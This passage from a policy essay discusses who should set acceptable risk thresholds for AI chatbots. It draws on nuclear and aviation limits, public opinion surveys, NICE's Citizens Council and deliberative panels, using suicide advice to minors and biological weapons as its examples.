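Some regulators have written one of these concerns into their limits. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear rule under which the yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 × N people must not exceed 1 in 100,000 divided by N². The limit is 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. An accident that kills 100 times as many people must be 10,000 times rarer, so the expected deaths allowed fall from one per 10,000 years to one per million years. Regulators can therefore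 state openly how much extra weight they give to large accidents, though this example doesn't establish that the Dutch weight is right.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, is more sceptical of public fears. In *Risk and Reason* (2002) and *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that people overestimate dangers that come easily to mind, tend to neglect probability when an outcome frightens them, and overlook the harm that a precaution can do. He wanted experts to do cost-benefit analyses, and he wanted officials who were partly insulated from public alarm to use them. He thought governments should respond to people's values but not to their factual mistakes.

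One terrible transcript could turn public opinion towards a rule that makes chatbots refuse to discuss suicide. The public may overlook the teenagers whom this rule harms, because they will leave no transcript. A cost-benefit analysis would at least include them, but someone has to decide how to value each harm and benefit. According to Koessler and colleagues, maritime regulators worked out how much benefit should outweigh one death partly by using companies' revenue to measure benefits. A free conversation that helps a teenager through a crisis earns a chatbot company almost nothing, so that method would count it as worth almost nothing.

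In "Fear of Democracy", a 2006 *Harvard Law Review* reply to Sunstein, Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues argued that what people believe about a danger depends on how they think society should work. For example, people who value individual freedom and markets tend to play down environmental and industrial risks, while people who care more about equality take them more seriously. If so, a dispute about chatbots may partly be about how far to trust large companies or the state, and an agency that treated one side's view as an error would be taking the other side's values for granted.

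Sunstein answered that culture often works through the same mental shortcuts, so a cultural belief can still be wrong. He is surely right about some beliefs, such as how many deaths chatbots caused last year. The difficulty is telling an error from a value, and one practical test is to correct the error and see whether the person's opinion changes. A parent who wants a ban might change their mind on learning that a failure rate is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10. Another might still want the ban because they believe a company should not experiment on children. Opinion polls usually don't show which of these reasons a parent has.

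#### Regulators or companies

Koessler and colleagues prefer regulators to companies for setting risk thresholds, arguing that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives, particularly when a company's activities can harm people outside it. The incentives argument is easier to support, since a company gets the revenue from a release while other people bear most of the risk. A regulator has greater legitimacy only if elected politicians gave it the job. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that even then, a regulator can't assess whether a system is safe enough until society has settled what trade-off between risk and benefit it accepts.

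*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on statistical certificates for AI systems, argues that neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves can choose the acceptable failure rate. It calls for structured public deliberation, and cites the expert consensus behind aviation's limit of one in a billion as a comparable process. Aviation is a poor model for public deliberation, though, because regulators based that limit on past accidents and a guess. Some uses of AI have no accident record to start from, so, as the paper recognises, the deliberation would have to create a consensus as well as record one.

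### What surveys find

Surveys are the cheapest way to find out what limit the public wants. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a University of Queensland survey of 933 Australians, in which 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. To cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure AI is safe.

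With 933 respondents, random sampling error is at most about three percentage points, but how respondents understood the questions is a much bigger source of uncertainty.

#### The comparison with flying

Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, with about 150 deaths a year worldwide, and says experts consider AI at least 4,000 times riskier than flying. He cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%. The per-flight risk and the forecasts aren't directly comparable, because a flight lasts a few hours and the forecasts cover about 75 years.

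The figure of 4,000 seems to come from comparing deaths per year. Noetel likens the danger from AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day. If each carried 300 people, the crashes would kill about 550,000 people a year, roughly 3,700 times the current 150.

The table compares the lower forecast, 2% by 2100, with flying in several ways. It assumes a world population of 8 billion.

| What the AI forecast is compared with | Ratio if a catastrophe killed everyone | Ratio if it killed one person in ten |
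|---|---|---|
| The risk of one flight | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| 75 years of flying twice a year | 4,000 | 400 |
| 75 years of flying 50 times a year | 160 | 16 |
| 150 deaths a year, using expected deaths from AI | 14,000 | 1,400 |

AI comes out riskier in every row, so Noetel's broad conclusion holds if the forecasters are even roughly right. But the size of the gap depends almost entirely on the unit and on what counts as a catastrophe, so a regulator couldn't derive a limit from it.

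A regulator that applied the 94% result to suicide advice would face the same problem, because it could claim public support for two very different limits. Suppose people have a billion conversations with chatbots every day. If the regulator allowed each conversation the same risk as a flight, 1 in 30 million, chatbots could contribute to about 12,000 deaths a year. If it allowed chatbots to contribute only to as many deaths as airline crashes cause, the limit would be 150 a year.

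In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, more than 270 experts estimated the chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, and put it above 10% for five kinds of risk, even with practical safeguards. MIT Sloan reports a similar comparison by Thompson, one of the researchers, who said that the aviation or nuclear power industry would treat risks at that level as intolerable. That is true of deaths, but the study's definition of a catastrophe also included financial losses, which the best-known limits in those industries don't cover. The five risks also overlap, so their probabilities can't be added together.

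#### What people would give up

The question about a ten-year delay is more useful because it includes a trade-off, but respondents had to imagine much of that trade-off. Cutting the risk from 5% to 0.5% would prevent 45,000 expected deaths if a catastrophe killed a million people, and 36 million if it killed a tenth of humanity. Suppose the delay also postponed medical advances that would have saved a million lives a year, or ten million over the decade. The delay would then lose far more lives than it saved in the first case, but save lives on balance in the second.

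Another question in the survey spelled out the benefits. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. So many people remain very cautious when they can see what they would give up, although far fewer than 80% took the cautious side. The two questions also used different levels of risk, so we can't attribute the difference to the benefits alone. In a discussion of an earlier survey, *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, one of its researchers acknowledged that they didn't know whether making the trade-offs more prominent would have changed people's answers.

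Polls can give different results even on simple questions. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 46% of Australians said that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. The Lowy Institute, a think tank, found 64% in March and 65% in November, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026). Opinion is unlikely to have moved 18 points in a month, so differences in the wording, the answer options or the sample probably explain most of the gap. The rise in the Lowy Institute's own polling, from 52% in 2024, is better evidence that Australians have become more worried than a comparison between the two organisations.

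*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys from North America and Europe and likewise concluded that results depend heavily on how researchers frame their questions. It found general support for regulating AI, but often only low to middling trust in technology companies or governments to manage it well. A regulator can therefore cite surveys as evidence that people want regulation, but not that they want that regulator to set the risk threshold.

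Experts aren't always more relaxed about AI risk than the public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 specialists from the United States and elsewhere. Most of them thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate to lead the world in AI. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey.

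### Asking citizens to deliberate

A survey gives people less time and information than an assembly does. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that organises public input on AI, asked 1,000 Americans what mattered most for making AI safe. OpenAI had agreed beforehand to consider the results and respond. The project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that participants saw two statements at a time, chose the more important one, and could add their own. Of the 136 statements on the final list, 92 came from the organisers and 44 from participants, who wrote all of the top five.

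The top-ranked statement was about people relying too much on technology they don't understand. A call for sufficient regulation came second, and a call to remove regulations and let AI run wild came last. Participants generally prioritized good oversight over preventing any particular harm.

These rankings do little to help a regulator set a threshold. Someone can rank preventing harmful answers near the top without having a view on whether 1 in 1,000 is too many. The organisers also removed statements they couldn't act on, including one that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. That was reasonable for a project about testing language models, but it removed an option before anyone voted, which is the kind of influence Fischhoff and colleagues had in mind.

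Six participants later met OpenAI. The organisers picked them from the first few people to volunteer, so they weren't a representative sample of the 1,000. The full sample matched the American adult population by age, sex, income and region, but included nobody under 18.

#### Citizens and a real threshold

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has asked citizens about an actual threshold. NICE advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost. It measures this in pounds per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life in full health or its equivalent. In 2008 it usually recommended treatments that cost less than £20,000–30,000 per QALY. A £60,000 treatment that gave a patient two more years in full health would cost £30,000 per QALY, the top of that range.

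In November 2008, NICE asked its Citizens Council, whose members broadly represented the adult population, when it should recommend treatments above the range. Rx Communications' *Is it time for NICE to revise its threshold?* (2009) reports that NICE's clinical director reminded members that the health service would never have enough money for everything, so they had to face a trade-off that surveys often leave out. The council's *Departing from the threshold* reports that only two of the 29 members present thought NICE should never go above the range. At an earlier meeting, the council had voted 24 to 2 that NICE should consider the severity of a disease.

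The Council advised on exceptions and principles, while others made the decisions. Its members described NICE's committees as doing "for real what we have done only in our imaginations". PharmaTimes' *Citizens group meets to consider when NICE should back pricy drugs* reports that the members' conclusions would go out for public comment and then to a technical workshop on the range. *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health* explains that the values in NICE's decisions were ultimately those its board endorsed. Still, the idea that severity matters lasted, and in 2022 NICE adopted formal adjustments for severe illness after what Vallejo-Torres, a health economist, describes as extensive review and deliberative public engagement.

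Vallejo-Torres contrasts this with the recent debate about raising the range. In 2026, after a government decision, NICE raised the range to £25,000–35,000, the first increase in 20 years according to OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*. NICE expected to recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year, and said one aim of the change was to support the life sciences industry and the economy.

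The government also proposed letting ministers set the range in future. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* argues that the range is a matter of public policy for the elected government to decide, while NICE keeps control of its methods and individual recommendations. This is close to the argument that acceptable risk isn't a technical question. The change would give the range democratic authorisation, but it would also make the procedure less fair in one respect, by removing NICE's duty to consult on changes to its procedures that follow from a minister's direction.

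It would also let ministers consider industrial policy and investment, which are legitimate government concerns but can obscure harm to patients. In 2015, Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated that the health service produced an extra QALY for about £13,000 in its existing services. If that is right, spending £35 million on new medicines at £35,000 per QALY would gain 1,000 QALYs and displace about 2,700 elsewhere, and the patients who lost out would never know why. A minister who wanted AI companies to invest could similarly allow a higher failure rate for chatbots, and the families affected might never connect the harm to that decision.

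### Who speaks for suicidal teenagers

Minors can't vote in most countries, so an elected legislature represents them mainly through adults. Parents usually care more than anyone about their children's safety, but parents' and children's interests can differ on the points that a chatbot rule has to settle. For example, a parent may want an alert whenever their teenager mentions suicide, while the teenager may want privacy.

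Existing law gives children as well as parents a say. California allows children aged 12 and over to consent to outpatient counselling if they are mature enough, and a therapist can leave parents out where involving them would be inappropriate. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has not ratified, gives children a right to express their views on matters that affect them and to have those views given weight according to their age and maturity. A regulator could apply the same idea by asking a panel of 14- to 17-year-olds about alerts, refusals and the tone of replies.

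A trial published in *JAMA* in 2005 gives organisers good reason not to exclude teenagers automatically for fear that discussing suicide would put them at risk. Madelyn Gould and colleagues randomly assigned 2,342 high school students to surveys with or without questions about suicide, and the questions didn't increase distress or suicidal thoughts. A panel that met for several days would be more demanding than a survey, so it would still need clinical support.

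People who have been suicidal also know things that clinicians may not. In the tests by Rein and colleagues, clinicians disagreed about whether a chatbot should name a user's distress explicitly. Someone who has felt that distress could say whether having it named felt helpful or scripted. Bereaved parents may know that a chatbot's warmth gave their child a reason not to talk to them, which no test of individual replies would reveal.

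This knowledge is much better for defining a bad reply than for estimating how often one occurs. It comes mostly from the extremes, from bereaved families and from people who say a chatbot saved them. Those who died can't give their account, and hardly anyone represents teenagers whom a chatbot turned away, because they may not know that another answer was possible.

Choosing members at random wouldn't solve this. About 5% of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so a random panel of 30 adults would have about a 21% chance of including none of them. It would also include no minors. Organisers would have to recruit people from both groups deliberately and defend their choice of representatives.

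#### What fairness requires

Dutta Roy, who works on health-care AI at the American company Kaiser Permanente, compares two philosophers' answers. John Rawls asked what rules people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Dutta Roy argues that someone who might turn out to be Sewell Setzer, the Florida teenager whose mother sued Character.AI, would reject a product that benefits the company and the typical user but places the burden on the suicidal adolescent.

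That conclusion depends on what the chatbot does for other suicidal adolescents. In the earlier example of 100,000 minors at serious risk, bad answers caused five deaths, and good answers prevented nine or ten if they were effective enough. In that case, someone who knew only that they would be one of the 100,000 would be slightly safer with the chatbot. If good answers did nothing, they would be safer without it. Rawls's test makes the interests of suicidal teenagers central, but applying it requires evidence about what helps them, and that evidence is missing.

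Danielle Allen, by contrast, emphasises who held power when the rules were made. On Dutta Roy's reading, a survey in which 92.7% of young users called chatbots' mental health advice helpful would not reassure Allen, because the users had no part in designing the product. She would also not count the Senate hearing at which bereaved parents spoke as participation, because the harm had already happened. The point about the hearing is persuasive, but the one about the survey goes too far if it means that user satisfaction can never count in a chatbot's favour, because users' judgement would then matter only when they complained.

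Dutta Roy proposes an independent council with the power to delay a launch. Its members would include users with first-hand experience, health professionals, ethicists, and representatives of young people and of communities that existing services neglect. Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, would go further and give affected groups a veto over high-risk uses of AI. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to identify these groups' representatives and establish their right to speak. Suicidal teenagers, for example, have no organisation that could choose a delegate. A veto would also favour the default. If the group could block a release but not a refusal policy, the veto would not help teenagers who wanted a more open chatbot.

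### Who speaks for the victims of an epidemic

If an American chatbot helped someone engineer an epidemic, most of the deaths could occur outside the United States. The country has about 4% of the world's population, so if the deaths were spread evenly, about 96% would occur in other countries, whose citizens can't vote for Congress or sit on an American citizens' panel. Koessler and colleagues suggest that limits on harm from AI may need to apply worldwide because companies offer their services globally.

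Counting only domestic deaths would greatly change the level. In the earlier example, a safeguard costing $200 million a year prevented $1.3 billion a year in expected harm from a biological attack. A regulator that counted only Americans would put the benefit at about $55 million and reject the safeguard. American agencies have traditionally focused their cost-benefit analyses on domestic effects, so the legislature would need to say explicitly that foreign deaths count.

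Some people in other countries would not want a stricter limit. Dreksler and colleagues report that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. Someone who lives a day's journey from a doctor might accept more risk in exchange for medical advice from a chatbot than a Londoner would. But that person might also live where an epidemic would overwhelm the hospitals first.

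Governments could negotiate a shared limit, which would give other countries some say. The countries where the leading developers are based would have the least reason to agree to a strict limit, since they get most of the revenue but would suffer only a small part of the expected deaths. Governments also don't always represent the people most at risk within their own borders.

A public panel also can't examine the most sensitive tests, because they are secret, but it can set risk limits without seeing them. For example, it could decide in advance that a company may release a model if the added yearly chance of an attack is below 1 in 100,000, must add safeguards if it is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, and must withhold the model if it is higher. Scientists with security clearance could then report which range the model falls in. The public would still have to trust the scientists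 about the range, but the panel, rather than the scientists, would decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Dividing the work

No single body has a good claim to every part of the decision. A legislature is authorised to decide but has little technical knowledge, scientists can estimate a risk but have no mandate to accept it on the public's behalf, and a citizens' panel can consider trade-offs carefully but is not answerable to anyone. The table illustrates one way to divide the work, which no country has adopted.

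| Task | Suicide advice to minors | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature fixes the principle | Whether lives saved may offset lives lost, and whether minors need a stricter limit | Whether foreign deaths count equally, and how much extra weight mass deaths carry |
| Agency sets the number | The highest failure rates for bad replies and for refusals | The highest added yearly chance of an attack from all companies together |
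| Scientists make the estimate | Outside testers and auditors of real conversations | Scientists with security clearance |
| Citizens' panel advises | Young people, people who have been suicidal, bereaved families and randomly chosen adults | Randomly chosen people from several countries |

The legislature is most likely to fail by not deciding whether saving some teenagers can justify harming others. If it says only that chatbots must not create an "unreasonable" risk to children, the agency has to make that choice for it. In the United States, a court might then overturn the agency's decision. The Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance, and keeping a widely used chatbot off the market might qualify.

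A legislature could write the threshold into the law itself, but it would then be hard to change. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. As chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces, the ban began to cover risks that few people would worry about. Congress didn't exempt pesticide residues until 1996. A failure rate fixed by law in 2026 could soon be far too lax for improved chatbots, or rest on a test that no longer measured anything useful.

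Agencies can come to favour the companies they regulate, since those companies supply much of the data and employ many of the experts. Standards bodies have a similar weakness. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes that organisations such as ISO and the engineering association IEEE turn publicly agreed failure rates into technical rules. But technical details can change the rate itself. If the public agreed on a failure rate for whole conversations and the standards committee applied it to single replies, far more conversations could contain a failure than the public had accepted. A committee made up mainly of company engineers, who have the time to attend, might not see the choice between the two as one for the public.

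Scientists can also make value judgements without meaning to. Unless the agency specifies whether a limit on deaths from biological attacks applies to the median estimate or to the much higher average, the scientists will decide whether a company meets the limit when they choose which statistic to use. Who hires them also matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a scheme from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. If companies could pick their own assessors, those who produced low estimates would get the most work.

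A cap under the scheme could also leave far more risk than the public would accept. In the scheme's worked example, which is an illustration and not a forecast, assessment and caps cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Half of the Australians surveyed wouldn't accept a 1% chance, even for large benefits. A government might still defend the 40% if the only alternative were 75%, but it would have to show that it had looked for other options.

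Citizens' panels fail most often because nobody has to follow their advice. OpenAI promised only to consider and respond to the Collective Intelligence Project's findings, and NICE's board could overrule its Citizens Council. Binding advice would create a different problem, because voters can't remove panel members chosen by lot. A legislature could instead require the agency to publish its reasons whenever it sets a looser limit than the panel recommended. A bereaved family could then find out who overruled the panel, and voters could hold the politicians who supervise the agency responsible.
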